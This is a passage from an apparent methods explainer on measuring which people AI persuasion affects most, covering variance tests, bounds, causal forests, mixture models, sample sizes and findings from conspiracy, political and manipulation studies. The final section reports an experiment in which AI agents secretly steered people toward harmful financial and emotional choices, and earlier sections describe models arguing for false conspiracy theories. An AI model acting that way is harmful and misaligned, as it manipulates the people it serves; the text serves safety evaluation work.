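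The choice of statistic can also change the conclusion. Another group used the same antidepressant data and concluded that the effect did vary, because the group divided each standard deviation by the mean. That correction assumes that the standard deviation grows in proportion to the mean. Volkmann and colleagues found that it barely grew, with a slope of 0.10 on logarithmic scales, where proportional growth would give a slope of 1.

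### Quantile effects

The variance reduces a whole distribution to one number. A quantile effect instead compares the two groups at a given percentile. For system B, the changes in belief would look like this:

| Percentile | Control group | System B | Quantile effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | −10.1 | −9.6 | 0.5 |
| 50th | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 90th | 19.2 | 22.8 | 3.6 |
| 95th | 24.7 | 32.4 | 7.7 |
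| 99th | 34.9 | 60.2 | 25.3 |

The system moved 4% of people by 50 points and nobody by 25. The table clearly shows that something unusual happens at the top, but it's wrong to read it as "the most susceptible 1% of people moved about 25 points".

The person at the 99th percentile with the AI may not have been at the 99th percentile without it. Fan and Park show that quantile effects match the percentiles of individual effects only if everyone keeps the same rank in both conditions and the quantile effect rises steadily from the lowest percentile to the highest. System B fails the first requirement because the 40 people it moves jump ahead of hundreds of others. Ranks would probably change a lot in any persuasion study that measures changes in belief, since a person's rank depends partly on noise.

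Quantile effects can also be zero when individual effects are large. If one person would end at 40 without the AI and 60 with it, and another would end at 60 without it and 40 with it, the AI moves each of them 20 points. The mean, the variance and every percentile stay the same.

### Bounds on how many people the AI affected

Even without assumptions about ranks, researchers can work out the smallest and largest share of people whom the AI could have moved by a given amount. Suppose 90% of the control group end at 20 or below, but only 70% of the AI group end at 30 or below. Then at least 20% of people would have ended at 20 or below without the AI and above 30 with it, which means the AI moved each of them by more than 10 points.

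The general method tries every possible pair of cut-offs and keeps the most informative. Write F₁(y) for the share of the AI group at or below y, and F₀(y) for the same share of the control group. Fan and Park's bounds on the share of people whom the AI moved upwards by more than δ points are:

- At least the maximum over y of F₀(y − δ) − F₁(y), or zero if that is negative.
- At most 1 minus the maximum over y of F₁(y) − F₀(y − δ), or 100% if that maximum is negative.

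The bounds for the two imaginary systems are wide, even if researchers know both distributions perfectly:

| Moved upwards by | System A, true share | System A, bounds | System B, true share | System B, bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0 points | 100% | 5% to 100% | 4% | 4% to 100% |
| More than 10 points | 0% | 0% to 79% | 4% | 2% to 76% |
| More than 30 points | 0% | 0% to 35% | 4% | 0.1% to 35% |

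The lower bounds show that system B moved at least 2% of people by more than 10 points, a conclusion that system A's data don't support. The upper bounds barely help to tell the systems apart. Either system could have moved over a third of people by more than 30 points, because movements in opposite directions could hide large effects.

Real data can be just as inconclusive. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) reports a field experiment where the share of borrowers with a positive individual effect on one outcome could be anywhere from 28% to 96%. Information about each person, such as their starting belief, generally narrows such a range.

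The formula also needs a correction when outcomes fall into a few categories. Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, show that one of Fan and Park's two bounds is then valid but looser than necessary. For strengthened beliefs under explicit steering in Google DeepMind's finance studies, for example, the uncorrected formula implies that the AI made the difference for between 32% and 100% of people. The correction narrows this to 32–49%.

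For a safety evaluation, the lower bound may be more useful, because it can establish that an AI system had a large effect on at least some people. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to calculate such lower bounds with a stated level of confidence. The paper applies the method to a study of chromosome damage in 20 people exposed to benzene and 20 similar people who weren't. With 90% confidence, exposure would harm at least 15 of the 40 people, and would raise the percentage of damaged cells by at least 5 points in at least 9 of the 40.

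The method doesn't require effects to be equal or outcomes to follow a bell curve, and researchers can check every threshold without correcting for multiple tests. In a persuasion study, it could support the claim that a system moved at least 30 participants by 20 points or more, but researchers couldn't use it to identify those 30. Because information about which outcomes belong together is still missing, the minimum for a system like B would usually fall well below the true number.

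### A randomisation test for unequal effects

Researchers may first want to know whether effects vary at all. Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2014), in *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation*, propose a test of the null hypothesis that the effect is the same for everyone. It works as follows:

1. Assume that the AI moved everyone by the same amount, say 2 points.
2. Fill in the missing outcomes. A person in the AI group would have scored 2 points less without the AI, and a person in the control group would have scored 2 points more with it.
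3. Measure how much the shapes of the two groups' distributions differ, for example by lining up their means and finding the largest remaining gap between the curves.
4. Reassign people to the two groups at random thousands of times, using the filled-in outcomes, and measure the gap each time.
5. Calculate the p-value, which is the share of these reassignments with a gap at least as large as the real one.

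The true average effect is unknown, so the researchers repeat the test for every value in a 99.9% confidence interval and keep the largest p-value. They then add 0.001 to account for the chance that the interval misses the true value. Using only the estimated average can give misleading results. In one simulated experiment where the effect was the same for everyone, using the estimate gave a p-value of 0.09, and testing the whole interval gave 0.17. The correct value was 0.16.

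The test depends only on the random assignment, so it works for small samples and skewed outcomes. But it can easily miss modest differences in effects between people. In simulations with bell-shaped outcomes, Ding and colleagues set the standard deviation of the effects to a fifth of the control group's, which would be 3 points if the control group's were 15. The test detected this variation 25% of the time with 400 participants and 52% of the time with 800. When the standard deviation of the effects was half the control group's, the test detected the variation 93% of the time with 400 participants. The simulations also made detection easier, because the effects were largest for people who would have had the highest outcomes without treatment, which widens the spread of outcomes in the treated group.

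Researchers can use any measure of difference in step 3, but the choice matters when few people are affected. With system B, the largest gap between the two curves is about 3.5 percentage points, and chance often produces a gap nearly that large with 1,000 people per group. The ratio of variances would work better, because a few very large changes increase the variance a lot. Using this ratio within the randomisation test also avoids the usual assumption that outcomes follow a bell curve.

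Whether an effect is the same for everyone also depends on the scale used to measure it. Ding and colleagues give the example of a training programme that raises everyone's earnings by the same number of dollars, which is a larger percentage for poorer people. Similarly, if an argument multiplies everyone's odds by 1.5, someone who is 50% confident moves up 10 points to 60%, while someone who is 90% confident moves up only about 3 points to 93%. Dollars are the natural unit if the outcome is money in a risky fund, but on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement, it's less obvious that a move from 50 to 60 equals one from 85 to 95.

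Ding and colleagues applied the test to 3,586 children in a randomised study of Head Start, the US preschool programme. They rejected both a constant effect on vocabulary (p = 0.03) and a model that allowed the effect to differ by age, by whether the child was learning two languages and by earlier academic skills (p = 0.003). Something else made the programme work better for some children than others, but the test couldn't identify it. A persuasion study could use the same test to check whether the traits its researchers measured explain all the differences in effect between people.

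Effects may still vary between people even if the test doesn't detect it. Some people's scores could rise and others' fall in a way that leaves the overall distribution unchanged, although Ding and colleagues find it hard to imagine large effects cancelling out so exactly in practice. A more likely reason for a negative result is that the study was too small to detect the variation.

### Conversations that adapt to the user

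These methods assume there is only one version of the treatment. That is reasonable for a pill or a leaflet, but a chatbot's messages depend on what the user writes. Fresh and Shin (2026) argue in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* that people assigned to the same chatbot therefore don't receive the same treatment.

In one hypothetical example, a therapist and an internet troll both talk to a chatbot instructed to be rude. The therapist calms things down, and the conversation becomes fairly polite. The troll replies with an insult, and the exchange gets steadily worse. If their views of democracy then change by different amounts, it could be because they react differently to rudeness or because they experienced different amounts of it.

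Random assignment still identifies the average effect of being assigned to one chatbot rather than another, as long as the chatbot's rules stay the same throughout the study. The effect on each person then includes whatever the chatbot does in response to that person.

Effects can also differ by luck, because a language model can give different replies to the same message. Suppose a system happens to produce an overwhelming argument in 4% of its conversations and moves whoever is listening by 50 points. In an experiment with one conversation per person, its results would look exactly like system B's, with an average effect of 2 points and a variance of 321. The variance comparison and the randomisation test would both correctly detect unequal effects, but no one would be more susceptible than anyone else, and a search for traits that set the 40 affected people apart would find nothing. Only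 repeated conversations with the same people could distinguish the two cases. A control group that reads fixed text makes the problem worse, because only the AI group's treatment varies.

Explaining differences within the AI group by what happened in the conversations is also risky. Suppose participants in the DeepMind study who received appeals to guilt changed their minds less than those who received none. The appeals might be ineffective, or the model might have used them mainly on people who were already resisting. Fresh and Shin show that such comparisons mix the effect of a message with the characteristics of the people whose replies prompted it.

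One remedy is to randomise what the model says within the conversation. For example, researchers could randomly choose whether the model appeals to guilt or offers a factual reason at the fifth turn. This would measure the effect of that choice only at that turn, because the same words can seem sincere after a friendly exchange and sarcastic after a hostile one. The result would still be an average over everyone who reached the fifth turn.

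## Searching for vulnerable groups

A wider spread of outcomes in the AI group suggests that a system affects some people more than others, but it doesn't show who they are. To find out, researchers can compare people by traits such as age, education or trust in AI. They have to record these traits before the conversation, because the conversation itself may change them. (Someone's trust in AI may be high because a chatbot has just persuaded them.)

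### Planned comparisons between groups

The simplest method is to choose two groups in advance and estimate the average effect in each. In the earlier example, system B moved 8% of people over 75 by 50 points, compared with 3% of everyone else. Its average effect was therefore 4 points for the over-75s and 1.5 points for younger people. Statisticians call the difference of 2.5 points an interaction, and usually estimate it with a regression:

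Y = a + bT + cG + dTG + error

T is 1 for people who talked to the AI and 0 for the control group. G is 1 for people over 75 and 0 for everyone else. The coefficient b is the average effect on younger people (1.5 points), c is the difference between the age groups without the AI, and d is the interaction (2.5 points).

Suppose an experiment with 1,000 people in each condition produces these averages, and answers drift with a standard deviation of 15 points as before. The effect on the over-75s is significant, at 2.2 times its standard error, while the effect on younger people narrowly misses significance, at 1.9 times. But d is only 1.3 times its standard error, so chance could easily have produced the difference between the groups. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the system works only on older people. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, suggests this mistake as one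 reason why so many studies with too few participants report interactions. Researchers would need about 4,800 people in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

Detecting an interaction takes a large sample even when the two groups are the same size. An average effect compares two means, each based on half the participants, while an interaction compares four means, each based on a quarter. This doubles the standard error, as *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains. If the interaction is half as large as the average effect, its standard error has to be cut to a quarter, which takes 16 times as many people. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect would have about an 11% chance of detecting that interaction.

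### Testing many traits

Researchers who don't know which group to look for may test every trait they recorded. If they test 20 unrelated traits at the usual 5% threshold and none of them matters, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.25% for each trait. Researchers then need about 1.9 times as many participants to have the same chance of detecting a real difference.

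A correction works only if readers know how many tests the researchers ran. Preregistration helps because researchers publish their planned comparisons before they see the data. Medical journals and the US Food and Drug Administration require preregistration for subgroups in medical trials, according to *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2017). The paper also reviewed 189 randomised trials in leading economics journals and found that 76 reported at least one subgroup comparison.

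They also think that studying only preregistered groups wastes a lot of information. This is a serious drawback for AI persuasion, where a new system might be unusually persuasive to a group that nobody thought to list. Several methods try to find unexpected groups without mistaking chance differences for real ones.

### Causal forests

All of these searches aim at the average effect for people with particular traits. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, write it as:

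τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

E means the average, and X = x limits it to people with a given set of traits, such as 40-year-old women who distrust AI. The result is still an average, so it can hide large differences within a group. For example, with system B, the two age groups account for only about 1% of the variance in individual effects.

With one or two traits, researchers can estimate τ(x) by comparing groups directly. With a dozen, almost nobody shares the same combination. A causal forest lets the data decide which traits to group people by:

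1. Draw a random subsample of participants and divide it into two halves.
2. In the first half, try splitting people on each trait at different cut-offs, and keep the split that makes the estimated effects vary most. Split the resulting groups again in the same way until they are small. The sequence of splits is called a tree.
3. Sort people from the second half into these groups by their traits. In each group, subtract the control participants' mean outcome from the AI participants' mean outcome.
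4. Repeat this with many new subsamples. To predict the effect on one person, find the group that person belongs to in each tree and average the estimates.

Step 3 uses different people because the splits in step 2 partly reflect chance. If a group was chosen because its effect looked large, the effect will probably look smaller in new data. Wager and Athey call a tree "honest" if it never uses the same person's outcome both to choose splits and to estimate effects. Each tree divides its participants afresh, so everyone can still contribute to both tasks in different trees.

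Honesty can make forests perform worse in small studies. *Comparison of Methods that Combine Multiple Randomized Trials* (2023) leaves honesty out of its main simulations because it requires large samples, and cites earlier simulations of a randomised trial in which forests without it did better.

The splitting rule also makes small groups easy to overlook. If a share p of people is on one side of a split and the effects on the two sides differ by d points, the variance of the estimated effects is p(1 − p)d². Splitting people in half with a 4-point difference gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 4² = 4. Separating 2% of people with a 10-point difference gives 0.02 × 0.98 × 10², or about 2. Because the even split has the larger variance, the method would make it first and might then have too few people left to separate the 2%.

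*Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) warns that machine learning can miss real differences when there are many traits and the sample is small. Researchers also cannot check a forest's predictions against the truth, because they never see the same person's outcomes both with and without the treatment.

Researchers have begun to use causal forests to study AI persuasion. Costello and colleagues did so in an exploratory analysis of their conspiracy experiments, and Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) preregistered their causal forest analysis in *The As-If Machine*. They tested an AI system that helps people write a story about how a policy problem would affect their own lives, in one experiment on science funding (1,007 participants) and another on satellite security (894 participants). In the first experiment, familiarity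 with the issue, age, personal distress, income and mental imagery each predicted the size of an effect at the 5% significance threshold, but only familiarity remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

Distress illustrates why the correction matters, since a safety team might well expect it to make people vulnerable. In the first experiment, distressed people felt a smaller change in how close the problem seemed, compared with people who used the system to write about something unrelated. In the second, they felt a larger change, compared with people who read an expert's story. Neither result was statistically significant after correction.

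Age wasn't significant after correction either, but the evidence for it is better. The system had less effect on how close the problem felt to older people in both experiments (p = 0.010 and 0.015, against the same type of control). Correcting each experiment separately ignores this agreement. A researcher who noticed the age effect in the first experiment and tested only that effect in the second would have found a significant result.

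### How ranking can invent a vulnerable group

Researchers can also look for susceptible people by ranking groups on their estimated effect and describing those at the top. If they then use the same data to measure the effect in those groups, they can find a vulnerable group where none exists.

Suppose an AI system moves everyone by exactly 2 points. Researchers sort 2,000 participants by age, sex, education and region into 50 groups of 40, with 20 people from each condition in every group. Each group's estimated effect has a standard error of 15 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 4.7 points. If the researchers rank the groups by these estimates, the results will on average look like this:

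| Groups, ranked by estimated effect | Effect in the same data | Effect in new participants from those groups |
|---|---|---|
| Highest fifth | 8.5 | 2 |
| Second fifth | 4.5 | 2 |
| Middle fifth | 2.0 | 2 |
| Fourth fifth | −0.5 | 2 |
| Lowest fifth | −4.5 | 2 |

The highest fifth appears to move more than four times as far as the average person, and the lowest fifth appears to move away from whatever the AI argues, but all these differences come from noise. A conventional test would still make them look convincing, because the highest fifth contains 400 people and its apparent effect is more than four standard errors above the true average. It would also be easy to invent a reason why, say, older men without degrees in one region seem so easily persuaded.

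Machine learning can also find differences between people that don't exist. Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations in which the treatment had no effect on anyone, and trained a model on half of them to predict the treatment's effect on each person. When they grouped people by predicted effect, the average prediction differed widely between groups.

### Ranking and measuring on separate data

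The solution that Chernozhukov and colleagues propose is to rank people with one part of the data and measure effects with the rest:

1. Split the participants at random into two halves.
2. Use the first half to train any machine-learning model that predicts a person's effect from their traits, then stop changing the model.
3. Apply the model to the second half, and sort those people into bands, such as fifths, by predicted effect.
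4. In each band, subtract the control participants' mean outcome from the AI participants' mean outcome.
5. Compare the traits of people in the highest and lowest bands.

A poor model need not make the estimates in step 4 misleading, because people in each band were randomly assigned to talk to the AI or not, and the model never used their outcomes. If the model learned only noise, all the bands will tend to show about the same effect. In every group in the simulation, the estimates from the second half were closer to the truth than the model's predictions.

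A second check measures how well differences in predicted effects match real ones, using a coefficient, β₂. This is the covariance between the true and predicted effects divided by the variance of the predictions. It is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are noise. If β₂ is 0.4, a 10-point difference between two people's predicted effects corresponds to a real difference of about 4 points on average. Researchers can estimate β₂ from the second half without knowing anyone's true effect.

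The result depends partly on how the participants were split, and a researcher could keep trying new splits until one supported a favourite theory. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with many random splits and report the median estimate. To allow for the extra uncertainty, they double the median p-value and treat the median limits of the 95% confidence intervals as a 90% interval.

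A significant difference between bands is good evidence that some measured traits predict susceptibility. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that everyone is equally susceptible, because each step uses only half the participants and the model may have missed a real pattern.

### Mixture models and classes that don't exist

Researchers can use mixture models to look for susceptible people without data on their traits. A mixture model treats the outcomes as a blend of bell curves, one for each hidden class of people, and estimates the centre, width and share of each. With enough data, a model with two classes should estimate that about 96% of system B's users belong to a class centred on a change of 0 points and 4% to a class centred on a change of 50.

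The model also gives each person a probability of belonging to each class. If both curves have a standard deviation of 15 points, someone who moved 30 points has an 11% chance of being in the susceptible class. The chance rises to 54% for someone who moved 40 points and to 92% for someone who moved 50.

In a variant called mixture regression, classes differ in how strongly something affects them. *Psychosocial distress is a stronger correlate of psychiatric symptom burden* uses this method to look for a distinct subgroup that is more vulnerable to cannabis. To choose the number of classes in a mixture model, researchers usually use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra complexity.

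Skewed data can make one group look like two. If everyone belongs to one population but the outcomes have a long tail on one side, a single bell curve fits badly. Adding a second bell curve to cover the tail improves the fit, and researchers can easily mistake that curve for a separate group of people.

Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues (2020), in *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models*, measured how often this happens. They used a simulation design by Bauer and Curran, who had first exposed the problem in models that follow people over time. Each simulated person had five measurements, and everyone came from the same population. The table gives the share of samples in which BIC nevertheless preferred two classes:

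| Shape of the data | 800 people | 3,200 people |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 3% | 0% |
| Slightly skewed (skewness 1) | 15% | 86% |
| More skewed (skewness 1.6) | 41% | 100% |

A larger sample made the error more common, because it showed more clearly that one bell curve didn't fit. Changing the scale can also change the classes. In *Identifying typical trajectories in longitudinal data*, a study of body mass index, taking logarithms shrank the largest class from 88% to 75% of people and changed the other classes.

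Persuasion data are likely to be skewed, since many people barely move, a few move a long way, and the scale stops at 0 and 100. Guerra-Peña and colleagues recommend replacing the bell curves with skew-t distributions, which are more flexible. Using BIC with these distributions almost never produced a false class, but they didn't test how often it would miss a real one. System B's outcomes have a skewness of only about 0.8, so a single skew-t curve might fit them all without showing the 40 people the system moved as a separate class.

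Fitting the same model to the control group would help, because a class that appears in both groups has nothing to do with the AI. A class that appears only in the AI group could be a distinct set of vulnerable users, but it could also appear if effects vary smoothly from person to person and a few are very large.

### How small a group a study can detect

Even when researchers know which group to examine, their study may include too few of its members to detect an effect. A group that makes up 2% of a study with 4,000 participants has 80 people, or 40 in each condition. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the effect has to be about 2.8 × 15 × √(1/40 + 1/40), or 9.4 points.

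The smallest effect that studies of different sizes would detect 80% of the time is:

| Group's share of participants | 4,000 participants | 20,000 participants | 80,000 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 points | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |
| 10% | 4.2 points | 1.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 2% | 9.4 points | 4.2 points | 2.1 points |
| 0.5% | 18.8 points | 8.4 points | 4.2 points |

A study of 4,000 people could therefore miss an effect on 2% of them (80 people), even if that effect were several times as large as the averages the study reports with confidence. If it did find a statistically significant effect, the estimate might be far too high. Suppose the true effect on the 80 people is 3 points. Only estimates above 6.6 points would be significant, so any significant estimate in the right direction would be more than double the true effect.

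These figures also assume that researchers can identify the group's members perfectly. If a questionnaire flags 80 people but the AI affects only half of them, the average effect among those flagged is half as large, and detecting it takes four times as many people.

A related problem is that a rare harmful event may not occur in the study at all. If an event has probability p, the chance of seeing none among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who haven't yet had a particular disaster. If no one among 1,000 users acts on a chatbot's dangerous advice, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 people in every million.

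The rule also applies to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety. If a subgroup of 40 people talked to the AI and none came to harm, the true rate of harm for that group could still be about 7%. The rule covers only harm that the study would have detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm and for how long. A persuasion study that ends minutes after the conversation can't rule out harm the following week.

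### Larger samples, oversampling and adaptive recruitment

The most direct remedy is a larger sample, but halving the smallest detectable effect takes four times as many participants. To lower it from 9.4 points to 4.7 for a group that makes up 2% of the sample, a study would need 16,000 people instead of 4,000.

Oversampling achieves the same precision for the group without enlarging the main study. Researchers screen people with a one-minute questionnaire and recruit extra members of the group, for example 320 members and 3,680 others. They would have to screen about 16,000 people to find the 320, but screening a person costs much less than a full session.

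Researchers who oversample a vulnerable group have to weight each group by its share of the population when they calculate the overall average. If the vulnerable group is 2.5% of the population but 7.5% of the sample, and the effect is 10 points in that group and 2 points in everyone else, the population average is 2.2 points but the unweighted sample average is 2.6. Oversampling works only if researchers already know which group they want and people answer the screening questions honestly. Deliberately recruiting vulnerable people also raises ethical questions.

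Adaptive recruitment can help when researchers don't know which group to look for. They start with a broad sample, see which groups seem most susceptible, and recruit more people from those groups. To avoid the ranking error, they should then estimate effects from the new recruits alone. In the earlier example, where everyone moves 2 points, the highest fifth of groups would appear to move 8.5 points at first and 2 points in an equally large second sample. Pooling the two samples would give 5.3 points, more than twice the true effect.

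To compare these options, suppose one of 50 equally common groups moves 10 points and everyone else moves 2. The table gives the approximate chance of correctly detecting that the group is different, after correction for the number of groups tested:

| Design | Participants | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Group chosen in advance, ordinary sample | 4,000 | 66% |
| Group chosen in advance, oversampled to 320 people | 4,000 | Over 99% |
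| All 50 groups tested, ordinary sample | 4,000 | 18% |
| All 50 groups tested, larger ordinary sample | 16,000 | 92% |
| 2,000 people first, then 2,000 more from the ten highest groups | 4,000 | About 60% |

Knowing in advance which group is likely to be susceptible helps more than quadrupling the sample. When researchers don't know, recruiting in two stages makes much better use of 4,000 participants than testing every group at once. The first stage picks out the ten groups that appear most susceptible, and the second tests 200 people from each. The main weakness of this design is that the first stage has about a 20% chance of leaving out the group that is actually susceptible. The second stage is also hard to recruit for because the groups are small, so researchers would have to screen at least 10,000 people.

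### Unmeasured traits and missing people

None of these methods can find people by a trait that nobody recorded. Suppose the 40 people whom system B moves have all recently lost a spouse, and the study didn't record bereavement. A causal forest might detect a somewhat larger effect among older people, who are more likely to be widowed, but it couldn't separate the 40 from everyone else of the same age.

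Comparing variances could still suggest that something was missing, since age explains so little of the variation in system B's effects. A mixture model might detect the 40 as a class, but it couldn't show what they had in common.

People who never took part are even harder to account for, because the results contain no data on them. Costello and colleagues recruited participants through an online research marketplace, required them to use a desktop or laptop computer and screened out inattentive respondents. Only people whose belief in their chosen conspiracy theory was between 25 and 75 on the 100-point scale could continue. This range made it easier to compare arguments for and against a theory, but the results can't show how far an AI system would move a committed believer.

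Weighting can correct for having too few people from a group, as long as the sample includes some of them and they resemble those who are missing. A panel may include many bereaved people in their seventies but none who are too distressed to fill in a survey.

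## Who is moved more by AI persuasion

Several experiments are now large enough to compare how much AI systems persuade different kinds of people. The most detailed comparison comes from the four studies by Costello and colleagues, in which a language model argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about.

### Similar averages with different spreads

In the first study, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by an average of 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by an average of 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these two effects could easily be chance. But belief fell by at least 40 points for 16% of the people who heard arguments against the theory, while it rose by that much for only 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

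Those 16% account for at least 6.4 points (0.16 × 40) of the 12.1-point average, or more than half. The 7% account for at least 2.8 of the 13.6 points, about a fifth. Costello and colleagues suggest that arguing for a theory persuaded many people that it might have some merit, while arguing against it led fewer people to give it up more fully.

Part of the difference may come from the scale. Participants started at about 55 on average. A 40-point rise was possible only for people who started at 60 or below, and a 40-point fall only for those who started at 40 or above, so more people probably had room for a large fall. The studies had no control group, because earlier experiments had found almost no change in people who discussed an unrelated topic with an AI. Some of the large changes could therefore be drift, but drift of 40 points should be rare.

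### What the causal forest found

Costello and colleagues then pooled the four studies and used a causal forest to look for traits that predict larger or smaller effects. Without a control group, they couldn't estimate the effect of each kind of argument separately, so they estimated each person's "swing", the gap between where that person would end up after arguments for the theory and after arguments against it.

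The swing measures susceptibility rather than vulnerability, because it adds up movement in both directions. Someone who would rise or fall 15 points, depending on the argument, has a swing of 30. So does someone who would rise 30 points but never fall. Since the theories were overwhelmingly false, the second person is much easier to mislead.

The quarter of participants who were hardest to move had an estimated swing of 17.5 points, compared with 39.1 for the quarter who were easiest to move, and a test for systematic differences was significant (p < 0.001). It's tempting to conclude that some people are more than twice as susceptible as others. But participants also talked to different models, whose average effects varied almost as much:

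| Study | Model | Arguing for | Arguing against | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 25 |
| 3 | GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 16 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40 |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 41 |
| 4 | Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 39 |

The forest used only conversations in which the model argued for its assigned side. This raises the third study's swing to roughly 19, so average swings for these models ranged from about 19 to 41. The forest's inputs included the study, the model and the conspiracy theory, so much of the gap between the quarters may reflect what people discussed and with which model, rather than their personal traits.

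The results for individual traits are more informative, because they compare people with others in the same study:

- People who trusted AI more had a larger swing, by 5.4 points per standard deviation of trust.
- Frequent users of AI had a smaller swing, by 4.2 points per standard deviation.
- More educated people had a slightly smaller swing, by 1.6 points (p = 0.042).
- Women moved about 4 points further than men when the model argued against a theory, but not significantly further when it argued for one.
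- Age, race, religiosity, political identification and conservatism showed no reliable link with the swing.

Someone one standard deviation above average in trust would have a swing about 11 points larger than someone one standard deviation below, or roughly 5 extra points in each direction if the difference splits evenly.

The finding about frequent users is a little surprising, because they also tend to trust AI more, according to *Personalized to Persuade* (2026). The effects of frequent use and trust may partly cancel out. Frequent users could be harder to persuade because they have seen AI systems make mistakes, or sceptical people could have found more uses for AI. Either way, a smaller effect per conversation doesn't make frequent users safer overall, because they have more conversations.

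The null results for age and politics apply only to undecided people, because the researchers screened out everyone else. Committed believers might dismiss all counterarguments, or their belief might weaken more because it starts out stronger. The screening could also hide differences between groups. If most people in a political group firmly believe a theory, its few undecided members may be unusually open-minded compared with the rest.

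### Personalised arguments

If different people needed very different arguments, a model that knew its user should be much more persuasive. The large 2025 study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in three ways. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial attitude and written reasons for it. They trained others on conversations paired with this information and details such as the participant's age, education, party and trust in AI. They also had a second model use the same details to pick the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies.

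Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalising added more than 1 point in any of the studies. The average effect of a conversation was 9.4 points, so personalisation made it only about 5% larger. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive.

*Personalized to Persuade* found that tailoring can make an AI system less persuasive. A system that used the user's context changed people's confidence in experts less than one that didn't. Making the system warmer also reduced its effect, but combining warmth with the user's context offset the reduction.

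These results suggest that arguments that work on one person mostly work on others too, but they don't show that everyone's views shift by the same amount. If some people moved 20 points and others 2 whatever the argument, personalisation would add nothing, yet the differences between people would still be large. The comparison also understates the value of knowing the user, because a model without a profile can still learn a lot from what the person types.

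### People who disagree or know little about the issue

People who start out opposed to the AI's position tend to move further towards it than average. In the 2025 study, the average effect was 15.2 points among initial opponents, compared with 9.4 overall. In the conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, it was 26.5 points among initial opponents and 15.9 overall.

Regression to the mean doesn't explain the larger effect on opponents, since opponents in the control group would have drifted upwards too. But opponents start lower on the scale, so they have more room to move, and that alone is a poor reason to call them more gullible.

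Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested 14 characteristics of the people on the receiving end. Participants discussed UK policies with either an AI system or a human, such as an ordinary online worker or an elite debater. Only two characteristics changed the AI's advantage significantly after correction for multiple tests:

- The AI beat the human persuaders by 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement, and by 3.7 points among people at the 75th.
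- It won by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue, and by 5.4 points among those who knew more.

The analysis compares people an AI tried to persuade with people a human tried to persuade, not with people nobody tried to persuade. It therefore wouldn't detect a trait that made people easier for humans and AI alike to persuade.

Prior knowledge also affected how much people were persuaded in the October 2026 experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues, in which an AI system helped people imagine how a policy problem would affect their own lives. Compared with an expert's story, the system raised support for science funding by 0.32 standard deviations among people who said they knew little about the subject, and hardly at all among the rest. In the second experiment, on satellite security, familiarity made a significant difference only when the system was compared with writing about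 an unrelated topic.

In *The AI's Poker Face*, a second October 2026 study, 616 people in the UK talked about feminism, most aloud with GPT-4o and the rest in a short recording. The model had a larger effect on people who disagreed with it when it argued that feminism hadn't gone far enough, and when it had no assigned view. Disagreement made no significant difference when the model argued that feminism had gone too far. In that condition, it took up the reasons of about a quarter of the people who disagreed, compared with 92% of those who agreed, so opponents may have moved less because they heard weaker arguments.

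The study found no significant differences by age or gender, but it could have missed all but very large ones. Its largest average effect was 0.96 points on an 11-point scale, with a standard error of 0.16. Comparing that effect between men and women would roughly double the standard error, so the study had an 80% chance of detecting a gender difference only if it was at least about 0.9 points, nearly as large as the average effect itself.

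### Choices against a person's interests

Most of these experiments don't measure whether a change was bad for the person. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, came closer by giving 233 people hypothetical decisions with one good option and three harmful ones. The financial decisions were choices between products, and the emotional ones were about problems such as a conflict with someone. Each participant talked to one of three agents. One tried to help, one secretly aimed to promote a harmful option, and one had the same secret aim plus a list of psychological tactics.

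In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 61% of cases with the second agent and 60% with the third, compared with 28% with the helpful one. (The paper's abstract gives 36% for the helpful agent.) In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42%, 42% and 13%, in the same order. The second and third agents had almost the same effect, so the tactics made little difference.

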